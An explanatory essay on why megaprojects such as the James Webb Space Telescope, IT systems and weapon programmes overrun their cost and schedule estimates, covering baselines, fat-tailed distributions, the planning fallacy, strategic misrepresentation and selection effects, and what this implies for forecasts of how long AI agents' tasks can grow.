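# What schedule and cost overruns in megaprojects reveal about very long tasks

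## What counts as a very long task, and what an overrun measures

A megaproject is a project that costs roughly a billion dollars or more, takes years and involves many organisations. Examples include high-speed railways, new fighter aircraft and national health computer systems. Most megaprojects finish late and over budget. Researchers have argued for decades about whether this happens because the work is hard in ways that no organisation can remove or mostly because people estimate and run it badly.

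The James Webb Space Telescope, NASA's successor to Hubble, is a well-documented case. When the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the telescope in 2001, it expected a cost of $1 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2018). In 2009 NASA committed to a cost of $4.964 billion and a launch in June 2014. By the end of 2011 an independent panel had found those targets unachievable, a House committee had recommended cancelling the telescope, and NASA had drawn up a new plan for $8.835 billion. Workmanship errors and technical faults during assembly then delayed the launch again. The telescope launched in December 2021, seven and a half years later than NASA had committed to in 2009, at a cost of about $9.7 billion.

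### Person-time and calendar time

The definition of a megaproject above follows *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) by Bent Flyvbjerg, the Oxford researcher behind much of the data in this field. He also calls megaprojects "a completely different breed of project" from smaller ones. He may be right, but that claim is not part of the definition, because whether size and length bring difficulties of their own has to be tested against the evidence. Much of that evidence comes from projects costing less than a billion dollars. Boston Consulting Group, in the Victorian Government's *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021), included hospitals, schools and prisons costing US$250 million or more, and Dutch researchers treat a transport project as large from about €20 million.

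A task can be long in person-time, the total time everyone spends working on it, or in calendar time, the time from start to finish. A project that employs 500 people for four years takes 2,000 person-years and four calendar years. A historian who spends ten years alone on a book takes longer in calendar time but uses one two-hundredth of the person-time. Megaprojects are long in both senses. A billion dollars spent entirely on labour at $250,000 per person-year would buy 4,000 person-years.

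Person-time includes the hours people spend in meetings, waiting for each other and redoing work. Solo time, which is how long the task would take one skilled person, leaves those hours out. Team time is the shortest calendar time in which a large team could do the task. Suppose one engineer could write a program in 12 years, and a team of ten writes it in two. The team has used 20 person-years, eight more than the engineer would need alone. The extra eight are coordination cost, which is the time and errors that come from dividing work among people or organisations.

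### One tunnel, two overruns

Cost overrun is what a project cost minus what someone estimated it would cost, as a percentage of the estimate:

overrun = (actual − estimate) / estimate × 100%

Schedule overrun is calculated the same way, with durations in place of costs. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) adds two conditions. The estimated and actual costs must both be in constant prices, so that inflation is not counted as overrun, and the estimate must come from the same stage of every project compared. The estimate used to measure overrun is called the baseline. A large project has several possible baselines, including the estimate in the first business case, the one on which a parliament or board approves the project (the decision to build), and the one in the signed contract.

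In practice, analysts often measure overruns less strictly. The consultants working for Victoria compared nominal prices, assuming that the first estimates already allowed for inflation, and counted a project as late only if it opened more than six months after the announced date.

The size of an overrun depends on the baseline it is measured against. In a made-up example, a government approves a rail tunnel on an estimate of $1.0 billion and five years. Over the next three years, engineers drill test holes and the city asks for an extra station. A contractor then signs to build the tunnel for $1.5 billion in four years. It opens five years after the signing and costs $1.65 billion, with all figures in constant prices. Measured against the contract, the cost overrun is 10% and the schedule overrun is 25%. Measured against the estimate at approval, they are 65% and 60%.

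*Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) splits the history of 37 projects at the start of construction. Estimates rose by an average of 19.7% between the formal decision to build and that point. During construction, the projects came in 4.5% below the latest estimate. Someone who measured only from the start of construction would conclude that the Dutch build under budget. Even the formal decision is a fairly late baseline, since estimates had already risen by an average of 63.4% between the first figure and that decision.

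The Webb telescope has three usable baselines, and the overruns below measure the final cost against each of them. *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put that cost at about $9.7 billion.

| Baseline | Cost estimate | Launch date | Cost overrun | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 endorsement | $1 billion | none | about 870% | none |
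| 2009 commitment | $4.964 billion | June 2014 | 95% | 90 months |
| 2011 plan | $8.835 billion | October 2018 | 9% | 38 months |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the overruns in constant prices would probably be somewhat smaller. The 9% is based on the $828 million that NASA added in 2018. Expressing the delays as percentages also requires a start date. Counting from July 2008, when NASA reviewed and confirmed the project, the plan allowed 71 months to launch and the telescope took 161, an overrun of 127%.

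The right baseline depends on the question. The contract price is right for judging a contractor. To judge the decision to build, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, use the estimate at the time of that decision, because no later estimate can have informed it. Critics of their work prefer the contract price. Studies of how well people foresee very long tasks have reason to use the earlier baseline, since a forecast made three years into a project draws on what people learned in those years. The choice also affects comparisons between sectors. Governments usually announce a cost and a date earlier in a project's life than companies do, as the consultants for Victoria point out, so a public project can show a larger overrun than a private one that went no better.

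### Overrun and difficulty

An overrun is the gap between a forecast and a result, so it depends on the forecast as much as on the project. Flyvbjerg (2017), in *The Iron Law of Megaproject Management*, reports that dams run 45% late on average, so at that rate a dam planned for 10 years takes 14.5. If its planners had forecast 14.5 years, there would have been no overrun, but the dam would have been just as hard to build. A kitchen that a builder promises in one week and finishes in three has a schedule overrun of 200%, although it is much easier to build than a dam.

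How often projects overrun also depends on how cautiously their budgets are set. NASA generally budgets at 70% confidence, meaning that a project has a 70% chance of finishing at or below its budget. Even if NASA's probabilities were perfect, three projects in ten would overrun. At 80% confidence, two in ten would, with no change in the engineering.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the real problem is underestimation, and that overrun follows from it. Arithmetically, every overrun involves an underestimate, because the result exceeded the estimate. Saying that the estimate was too low explains an overrun only if we also say what it was too low compared with, such as what similar projects had cost or what this one would have cost under better management.

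### Three explanations and what would count for each

Suppose a project due in five years takes ten. Call E the estimate, D the time the task would have taken with perfect coordination, and W the time lost to poor coordination. Then

schedule overrun = (D + W − E) / E

If a project estimated at five years takes ten, the overrun is 100% whether a well-run project would have taken five years and the organisation wasted the other five (D = 5, W = 5), or the task needed all ten (D = 10, W = 0). Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence. Even if no time was wasted, there is still the question of whether the planners could have known that the task needed ten years.

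If the planners could have known how long the project would take, the overrun comes from a low estimate. They may have been optimistic, or they may have understated the figure on purpose to get the project approved. The most direct evidence would come from a reference class, which is a group of similar, finished projects. If those took about ten years, and a forecast based on them would have been about right, then the planners did not use information that was available. Using it should shrink the overrun without changing the actual duration.

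One-sided errors are also evidence of low estimates, but the average error can be misleading. A forecaster who honestly aims for the median outcome will be too low about as often as too high, but the average error can still be positive, because a project can cost three times its estimate and can never save more than the whole of it. In the full Dutch sample of 78 projects, the split was close to even, with 55% costing more than the estimate and 44% costing less, but the average overrun was 41.3% and the average saving was 13.9%. So how often projects overrun is better evidence of biased estimates than how far they overrun on average.

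If poor coordination is the main cause of overruns, the same kind of work should finish sooner or more cheaply when fewer organisations share it, when the plan stays stable or when one team has authority over the whole. Much of the rework, meaning work that people have to do again, should also come from handovers between groups. NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope Independent Comprehensive Review Panel Final Report* (2010) gives an example of avoidable waste. It found that managers kept within each year's budget by putting work off to later years, and that the postponed work typically cost two to three times as much because other tasks depended on it.

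Irreducible difficulty is the part of the cost or duration that would remain with honest estimates and perfect coordination. It causes an overrun only when it surprises the planners, which is most likely when nobody has done anything similar. Evidence for it would be experienced organisations that forecast from a good reference class but still take years, cannot go much faster by adding people, and miss their forecasts widely in both directions. Some of Webb's difficulty was of this kind. The finished observatory was too large for a deployment test in a vacuum chamber that imitates space, so engineers tested it piece by piece, in five rounds of assembly and testing that took about ten years, as GAO reported.

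This last explanation covers whatever difficulty remains after good estimates and good management. That difficulty may be inherent in the task, or it may be waste that nobody has yet learned to avoid, and we can rarely tell which from a project record alone. Long tasks done by one person are useful here because almost none of their difficulty comes from coordination.

The three quantities in the formula are not independent. The panel found that the low budget at Webb was part of the reason managers deferred work, and that the deferrals then raised the cost. Part of W therefore came from E. An honest budget in 2009 would have reduced the overrun both by raising the estimate and by lowering the final bill.

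The panel blamed budgeting and management, and called the technical work "commendable and often excellent". NASA's leaders had believed they had a 70% chance of launching in June 2014 on the approved budget, but the panel put the chance at zero. It conceded that it is hard to predict how long a new technology will take, and that several of Webb's had taken longer than forecast between 2002 and 2008. Eight years later Young (2018), who chaired another review of the telescope, gave Congress five causes for a further delay of 29 months: excessive optimism, the complexity of the system, human errors, problems already built in, and too little experience with parts such as the sunshield. Excessive optimism is a low estimate, and complexity sounds like irreducible difficulty, but human errors could count as either poor management or irreducible difficulty, since better management reduces them but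 cannot eliminate them. A review board studying one telescope can name causes but cannot check how the project would have gone without them, which requires comparing many projects.

Those comparisons particularly interest people who forecast AI. AI agents are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and checking results. Forecasters measure their ability by the length of the tasks they complete, counted in the working time of human experts, and now extend the trend to tasks of months and years. If megaprojects run late mainly because planners understate time and cost and organisations lose time coordinating people, overruns are weak evidence against such forecasts. But if tasks get harder as they get longer, that would be a reason to expect the trend to slow.

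## How often and how far large projects overrun

The best-known figures on overruns come from a database that Flyvbjerg has built over several decades. It holds more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, the oldest from 1910, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business. Of these projects, 91.5% went over budget, finished late or both. The other 8.5% met both targets, but only 0.5% of all projects also delivered the benefits their planners had promised, Flyvbjerg told the interview site Thought Economics.

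The 91.5% includes projects that missed either target, so it does not mean that nine in ten overspend. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of 23 types of project. According to Percival's summary of its data, 5,360 of the 11,011 projects were in information technology (IT), and only about 41% of those went over budget. Even if every other project overspent, at least about 29% of the whole sample kept to budget. If the full database resembles this sample, at least one project in five kept to its budget but finished late.

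### Averages by type of project

Average overruns differ greatly between project types. The figures below for nuclear storage, the Olympic Games, nuclear power, IT, wind and solar come from *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, as reported in Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns*. The others come from Flyvbjerg and Bester's *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), which covers public investments and measures overruns in constant prices from the decision to build.

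| Type of project | Mean cost overrun | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear storage | 238% | Lin |
| Olympic Games | 157% | Lin |
| Nuclear power | 120% | Lin |
| Dams | 96% | Flyvbjerg and Bester |
| IT | 73% | Lin |
| Rail | 40% | Flyvbjerg and Bester |
| Tunnels | 36% | Flyvbjerg and Bester |
| Bridges | 32% | Flyvbjerg and Bester |
| Roads | 24% | Flyvbjerg and Bester |
| Wind power | 13% | Lin |
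| Solar power | 1% | Lin |

Every Olympic Games in Flyvbjerg's data went over budget, and so did 97% of the nuclear power projects. Solar and wind farms do much better, probably because their builders install the same small unit many times.

Flyvbjerg and Bester collected data on 2,062 public investments made in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013, with cost data for 1,603 of them. The average cost overrun was 39%, but this depends heavily on the mix of projects. Roads, which had the smallest average overrun, made up 869 of the 1,603, and without them the average would be about 57%. (Their text puts the overrun on dams at 85%, but the totals in their table are only consistent with the 96% listed there.) They found no improvement over the 86 years of data.

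### The average software project

The most quoted figure for software comes from the Standish Group, an American research firm, which reported in its 1994 CHAOS report that projects cost 189% more than estimated on average. In 2006 Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold, two Norwegian researchers who study software estimation, found that other surveys gave far smaller overruns and that Standish's method of choosing projects may have strongly favoured failures. They concluded that 189% was probably much too high for a typical software project of the 1990s.

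*Double Whammy* (2013), which calls the CHAOS report "infamous", lists ten studies of estimation with average cost overruns of 33–34% and an average schedule overrun of 22%. Nobody should use the 189% figure any more, but 33% alone is not an adequate replacement, because later averages vary widely. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found a mean cost overrun of 27% in 1,471 IT projects, while a larger sample published in 2022 had a mean of 80%.

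In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found that the typical public-sector IT project kept to its budget but took 24% longer than planned. The 2022 sample also had a median cost overrun of about zero. The average changed because of a minority of very bad projects.

In the 2011 sample, one project in six overran by 200% on average. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the mean, which is more than the whole 27%, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget. The book has a more extreme version. In its data 18% of IT projects overran by more than half, and the average overrun among them was 447%. They add

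0.18 × 447% ≈ 80 percentage points

to the mean. The mean for all IT projects was 73%, so the remaining 82% of projects must have cost about 9% less than their estimates.

### Fat tails

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme results are common enough to dominate the average. Men's heights do not have a fat tail. Suppose they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 178 cm and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 7 cm. Men taller than 192 cm would average about 195 cm, and men taller than 199 cm would average about 201 cm, so the average exceeds the threshold by less as the threshold rises. With a fat tail like that of IT project costs, the average exceeds the threshold by more as the threshold rises.

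*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) examines this tail using data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies, through freedom of information requests, and the rest from 29 firms that agreed to share their records. For the 4,677 projects with both an estimated and an actual cost, the paper calculates the ratio of actual to estimated cost, so a ratio of 2 means a project cost twice its estimate. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, but the mean ratio was 1.8.

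The worst case in the sample was a small job to customise a workflow system. Its planners budgeted $1,500, and it cost $425,000. The average overrun counts all 4,677 projects equally, so this one job adds about six percentage points to it.

For ratios above 2.0, the data fit a power law, which is a distribution where the chance of exceeding a value shrinks by the same factor each time the value doubles. If X is the cost ratio and u is a threshold in the tail, then among projects beyond u

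P(X > x) = (u / x)^a

Here a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a fatter tail. The fitted index is 1.3. The paper reports 2.3, which is the exponent of the probability density and is always one higher than the tail index. With an index of 1.3, about 41% of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate would cost more than four times their estimate, and about 12% would cost more than ten times.

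The average beyond the threshold follows from the same formula. The density beyond u is a × u^a / x^(a+1). Multiplying it by x and integrating from u to infinity gives

average cost ratio beyond u = u × a / (a − 1), if a is greater than 1

With a = 1.3, projects above a given threshold average 4.3 times that threshold. Projects that cost more than twice their estimate should therefore average about 8.7 times their estimate, and those that cost more than four times should average about 17 times. The fitted tail contained 495 projects, or 10.6% of the sample. If they averaged 8.7 times their estimates, they would add about 81 percentage points to the mean overrun, which is essentially all of it.

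Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the power law with two standard statistics and could not reject it. They did reject the lognormal distribution, a common alternative with a thinner tail. They also found similar tails in small and large projects and in different kinds of IT system. But the fitted value of a depends on where the tail is assumed to begin, and it drops below 1 for thresholds between about 7 and 19 times the estimated cost. In the 2026 paper by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, IT is the only one of the 23 project types with a at or below 1, and Percival gives the figure as 0.92.

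When the index is below 1, the formula for the average no longer works, because the fitted curve has an infinite mean. Real costs are finite, since somebody eventually cancels the project, but the average of a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a bigger disaster. Even with an index of 1.3, a sample ten times as large should have a worst case about six times as bad. This may partly explain why the mean rose from 27% to 80% between the 2011 and 2022 studies, although the mix of projects may also have changed.

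Delays seem to have a thinner tail than cost overruns. In the 2022 study, the tail index for the schedules of 962 projects was 2.3. On that fit, about 20% of projects that take twice as long as planned end up taking four times as long as planned, compared with 41% for costs.

Applying these results to megaprojects requires extrapolation, because no project in the sample had a billion-dollar budget. The median budget was $0.7 million and the largest was $594 million.

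### A possible cause of the power law

As an explanation, Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a problem in one part spreads to others. They borrow a model of forest fires, in which lightning strikes one clump of trees and the damage depends on how many other clumps touch it.

Their simulation has 300 components, each costing one unit. About half have no connections, most of the rest connect to between one and five others, one connects to 25 and one to 75. The program picks a component at random and gives it an overrun of up to 280 units. Every component connected to it then has the same overrun, and so does every component connected to those. An overrun in an isolated component therefore less than doubles the project's 300-unit cost. If the overrun spreads to 100 components, the project can cost more than 90 times its estimate.

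After 5,000 runs, the simulated overruns had a power-law tail with an index of 1.5, close to the 1.3 in the data. This shows that the mechanism could produce such a tail, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism produced the real one. The simulated tail starts at about 29 times the estimate, while the real one starts at twice the estimate. The upper limit of 280 came from the worst project in the data, and the rule that an overrun spreads at full strength was a simplification. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on real projects, and they had no records of when during a project the overruns occurred.

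### American weapon programmes

Major weapon programmes fit the definition of a megaproject better than most IT projects, and GAO audits the most expensive American ones every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes with a combined planned cost of more than $2.4 trillion. The total estimated cost of the major programmes that GAO had also assessed a year earlier rose by $51.8 billion. Of the 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 became more expensive, 16 became cheaper and 10 stayed the same.

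These figures are changes since the previous year, so they are not overruns against an original baseline. They also combine changes in price with changes in the quantity bought. One of the largest increases came from the Gerald R. Ford class of aircraft carriers, because the Navy plans to buy more of them. The Army's cancellation of the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, counts as a 62% decrease in cost.

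Comparisons with the original plan are harder to find but more informative. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) gives two. The Department of Defense finished the original development programme for the F-35 fighter in March 2024, more than a decade late and $250 billion over plan. By June 2025, the estimated cost of the Sentinel nuclear missile, which entered development in 2020, had risen to more than $129 billion, nearly $35 billion (about 37%) above the first estimate. The Air Force is still restructuring the Sentinel programme.

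Forty-three major programmes have reached initial operational capability, meaning that some units have the weapon in a minimum usable form. They took 132 months (11 years) on average from the start of the programme. Another 17 have not reached that point and are scheduled to take 149 months on average. GAO thinks even this is optimistic, mainly because several programmes have postponed tests and reviews without moving their final dates. The average excludes six more programmes that have no new date yet.

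Cancelled programmes never reach a delivery time. The Space Force terminated a new control system for GPS satellites in April 2026, after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. GAO attributes much of this trouble to immature technology and to requirements set too early.

### Objections to the figures

In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, attacked Flyvbjerg's 2002 study of transport projects. Other researchers, including Lavagnon Ika, Jeffrey Pinto, Walsh and Walker, have also challenged the overrun record. The disagreement is partly about why estimates are too low, but much of it is about how to measure an overrun and which projects to count.

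The critics mainly object to the baseline, and would measure overruns from the contract instead. They see earlier increases in the estimate as a normal part of design, and think that calling them overruns makes the builders look worse than they are. The Dutch projects in the previous section show how much the baseline can matter, since they look slightly under budget when measured from the start of construction.

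Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* and again in a 2019 article on statistical error in research. They still argue that every project's overrun should be measured from the decision to build, because an average that mixes early and late baselines has no clear meaning.

Flyvbjerg has the better argument if the aim is to judge forecasts. But the critics are right that a large overrun measured from the decision to build does not show that construction went badly, and that headline figures often omit their baseline. For example, strategy+business gives the Webb telescope's overrun in Flyvbjerg's database as 450%, which does not match the overrun from any of the three baselines in the previous section. At a final cost of $9.7 billion, it would imply an estimate of about $1.8 billion.

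Changes of scope raise a similar problem. If a city adds a station to a tunnel, the tunnel costs more, but the original estimate may have been accurate for the original tunnel. The averages in Flyvbjerg and Bester do not separate added scope from higher costs for the same scope, so part of every average probably comes from additions to the original plans.

Flyvbjerg's side would answer that changes of scope are common enough that a good forecast should allow for them. There is also some evidence that these changes don't explain all of the overruns. If the extra money usually bought bigger or better projects, we might expect more people to use them than planners had forecast. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, rail projects cost 40% more than estimated and carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast. Roads cost 24% more and had 4% less traffic. This test is crude, because noise barriers and safety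 equipment add to the cost of a road without attracting drivers.

Ika and Pinto also argue that cost and time are too narrow a measure of a project's success. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark cost 45% more than estimated, but its benefits were 90% higher than forecast, and it made money. Flyvbjerg and Bester include the bridge in their sample and accept the point for individual projects. But in 80% of cases, higher benefits did not make up for the cost overrun.

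Nobody has drawn a random sample of the world's large projects, and Flyvbjerg and Bester used every project for which they could find reliable records. They believe this makes their averages too low, because organisations that manage projects badly tend not to publish the results. The averages could instead be too high if auditors and journalists uncover the most detailed records on projects that have gone wrong.

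The IT study allows a partial check on selection bias because it covers both firms that volunteered and federal agencies that must disclose their records by law. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to take part, so they may well be unusual. But the tails of the two groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that volunteering did not create the fat tail. Neither group includes cancelled projects, and adding those would probably make the record worse.

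Flyvbjerg and Bester concede another bias that favours the critics. If five proposed tunnels would each cost $1 billion, honest engineers might estimate them at $0.8, $0.9, $1.0, $1.1 and $1.2 billion, which is right on average. If the government approves the two that look cheapest, they overrun by 25% and 11%. The finished projects then show an average overrun of 18%, even though the estimates were unbiased, because the overestimated tunnels never got built. This kind of selection affects any database of completed projects, and nobody can correct for it without records of the rejected proposals.

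The ranking of project types holds up fairly well against these objections, because Flyvbjerg measures every type from the same stage. A later baseline would shrink most of the average overruns, but it probably could not bring nuclear power (120%) down to the level of solar (1%). The general finding that public projects cost more than the estimates on which governments approved them also holds up. Flyvbjerg and Bester cite more than a dozen smaller studies by other researchers with similar results, including work by Britain's National Audit Office and the US Federal Transit Administration. In every sample of IT projects since 2011, the typical project was on budget and a small minority went far over, although the same research group collected all the samples.

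The exact averages are less reliable because they depend on the baseline, the mix of projects and, where tails are fat, the sample size. The 91.5% figure is less reliable still, because it also depends on how late a project must be to count as late. The consultants for Victoria allowed six months' grace, and a rule like that can cause many late projects to be counted as on time.

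## Why the first estimate is too low

Most of the averages above compare a project's final cost with the estimate at the decision to build, so they measure how far that estimate fell short. Three causes could make the estimate too low even if the work were no harder than it looked. Planners may sincerely believe an optimistic plan. They may know the plan is too optimistic and give a low figure to get the project approved. Or they may estimate honestly, and the government may then choose the projects whose estimates happen to be low.

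The Sydney Opera House could be an example of any of these. In 1957 its planners expected it to open early in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million, according to *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). Nobody can tell from those figures what the planners believed, or which other proposals the opera house beat.

### The planning fallacy

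The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take while knowing that similar tasks ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979 and distinguished two ways to forecast. A planner who takes the inside view lists the steps of the task, estimates the time for each and adds up the estimates. A planner who takes the outside view looks up how long similar tasks took.

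An inside-view estimate tends to be too low because the plan leaves out delays that are individually unlikely. Suppose a plan has ten sequential steps, and each has an independent 10% chance of a two-month delay. Leaving out any one of these delays is reasonable, but there is a 65% chance that at least one happens, and together they add two months on average.

Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada to predict when the thesis would be ready. Each student gave a best guess, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

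| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than their best guess and 14% longer than their worst case. That average leaves out four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the true overrun was larger. Although the guesses were too low, students who predicted longer times usually took longer, and the correlation between predicted and actual days was 0.77.

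A second experiment, on school projects and chores such as fixing a bicycle, makes it less likely that the students just named dates they hoped for. The researchers told some students that the purpose was to check the accuracy of predictions, and those students were as optimistic as the rest. On average, students were 74% certain of finishing a school project by the date they gave, but they finished only 37% of the projects by then.

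In a third experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 74% of their thoughts were about the future, 7% were about past experience, and only 3% were about things that might go wrong. The bias also seems to depend on whose task it is, because students who predicted when somebody else would finish made more use of that person's history and predicted a later finish than the actual one.

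Reminding people of the past is not enough to change their forecasts. In another experiment, students who had just described when they usually finished assignments were still too optimistic about the next one. The bias disappeared only when students also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern and describe how that might happen. On average, these students predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0 days. Their individual predictions were no more accurate, missing by an average of 1.9 days against 1.8 in the control group, but the errors now fell on both sides of the actual time.

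In 2005, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed a rival explanation, that people do consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were, so forecasts based on memory are too low. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found similar errors in people's judgements of past and future tasks. Familiarity with a task affected both kinds of judgement in the same way, as did a delay before judging. People did not underestimate tasks that were new to them, which fits the memory account well because they had no misleading memories of those tasks.

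This account is harder to fit to the students in Buehler's study. They remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, and a forecast based on that memory would have been far too pessimistic. The two accounts may describe different errors, one about how long a task takes once started and the other about when it will be finished.

Both accounts imply that anyone planning a large project should use written records. In all three experiments in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008), people predicted a task's duration more accurately when told how long it had actually taken them or others.

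### From minutes and weeks to years

Across the research as a whole, people are less optimistic than the planning fallacy suggests. In *Time Predictions* (2018), Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general tendency to predict too little time. The average error was 20–30%, with about as many overestimates as underestimates. Software developers were unbiased or even pessimistic about small tasks, but software projects of at least 100 work hours had a median overrun of about 20%.

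A similar pattern appears in much shorter tasks. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks of 1 to 15 minutes and found that people tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate the longer ones. Psychologists call a version of this Vierordt's law, which says that people overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones.

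The software evidence is mixed on whether this extends to years, with planners underestimating tasks more the longer they are. *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), a post on The Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering data, reports that people underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones.

The disagreement may come from how analysts sort the tasks. Suppose 20 teams build identical bridges and all estimate 100 weeks, but luck makes the actual times vary from 80 to 130. If we sort the bridges by actual time, the "long" projects all ran late. Now suppose every bridge takes exactly 100 weeks and the estimates vary from 80 to 130. If we sort by estimate, the "long" projects all finished early. The bridges are equally hard in both cases, so task length causes neither pattern. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting the task length themselves, but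 they can do this only for short tasks.

We also can't use the student experiments to predict how large a megaproject's overrun should be. Most of the days in them were waiting time. One assignment needed about an hour of work, and students finished it about a week after they received it. Megaprojects also wait for permits and money, but many people work on them full time, and professionals with access to records make the estimates. Even the 100-hour software projects are tiny by comparison, since a billion dollars might buy 4,000 person-years of work, or about seven million hours.

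The experiments are better evidence that people habitually plan from the steps of the current task, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. Professionals do this too. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long teams of technicians would take to complete overhauls at power stations.

### Error or lie

Flyvbjerg argued for many years that this kind of honest optimism was a minor cause, and that the main one was strategic misrepresentation, which is deliberately understating cost or time to get a project approved. He made the case with Holm and Buhl in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, using 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28%.

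The researchers attributed the low estimates to people with a reason to understate the cost, after rejecting three other explanations. If planners had made honest mistakes, their estimates should have been too high about as often as too low, and they were not. If planners had lacked data or experience, their estimates should have improved, but overruns were as large in recent projects as in those of 70 years earlier. Optimism could produce low estimates, but the researchers found it hard to believe that a whole profession would stay optimistic for 70 years without learning. Engineering firms have a reason to understate the cost because they get work when a project goes ahead. American cities compete for limited federal transit grants, so a city that submits an honest estimate may lose the money to one that understates its costs.

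The direct evidence of lying comes mainly from Martin Wachs, an American researcher who interviewed officials, consultants and planners working on urban transit. In case after case, they told him they had to "cook" their forecasts. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimate and raised its passenger forecast to satisfy a local politician who wanted it built. Wachs studied only a few projects and called most of his evidence circumstantial. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl also wrote that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause, and that settling the question would require interviews with forecasters from a large number of projects.

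Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also report two small surveys. In one, 66% of the IT professionals surveyed admitted to having lied about predictions of time or cost. In the other, people said that such distortions were rare, but that managers often demanded lower figures without explaining how the work would shrink. The 1994 Winter Olympics in Lillehammer, Norway, show how the incentive to underestimate can work. The county that made the initial forecast of €100 million would receive most of the benefits and pay little of the cost, which came to nearly €1 billion.

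The argument by elimination assumes that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, but the evidence that forecasters learn is weak. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that independent studies of the Personal Software Process, a training programme that gives programmers feedback on their past predictions, found no improvement in accuracy. The Shape of Code also reports that developers' estimates don't improve with practice. Programmers get feedback within days or weeks, while a railway planner may have moved to another job, or retired, before the line opens. Seventy years of forecasts might therefore show no improvement even if the planners were honest.

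Flyvbjerg's emphasis has changed. In a paper quoted in the 2021 Conversable Economist blog post *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits*, he and Bester argue that the root cause of overruns is behavioural. They wrote that planners know about geology, bad weather and changes of scope but underestimate their importance in one investment after another. This explanation is much closer to the planning fallacy than to lying.

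Some planners have admitted to misrepresenting costs, but nobody knows how many do it. We can't infer the number from the size of the average overrun, because choosing projects with low estimates would produce the same result even if every estimate were honest.

### Choosing the project that looks cheapest

The tunnels in the previous section overran by 18% because the government approved the two of the five that looked cheapest. Overruns of this kind can be much larger. Suppose a government can build any one of ten railway lines. Each would cost $100 million, but nobody knows this. Honest engineers estimate the cost of each line, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. The government builds the line with the lowest estimate.

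The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. So the lowest estimate averages

$100 million − 1.54 × $20 million ≈ $69 million

which is about 31% too low. The line costs $100 million, and its overrun is

(100 − 69) / 69 ≈ 45%

No one lied or was optimistic, and the ten estimates taken together were correct. The average overrun across many repetitions of the exercise is slightly higher, about 49%, because the worst underestimates produce very large percentages.

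The effect depends on the number of options and the uncertainty of the estimates. If the government chooses between only two lines, the overrun is about 13%, and if there are ten lines but the estimating error is 10%, it is about 18%. The effect also occurs when the options differ in true cost. If the true costs varied with a standard deviation of $20 million, the chosen line would be cheaper than most, at about $78 million, but its estimate would average $56 million, so it would still overrun by about 39%.

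Economists call this the winner's curse when it happens in an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) applied the idea to Flyvbjerg's argument in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. They proved that if approval depends at all on an imperfect forecast, approved projects will on average turn out worse than forecast, even when the forecasts for all the candidates were unbiased. The gap grows when a government raises the bar for approval.

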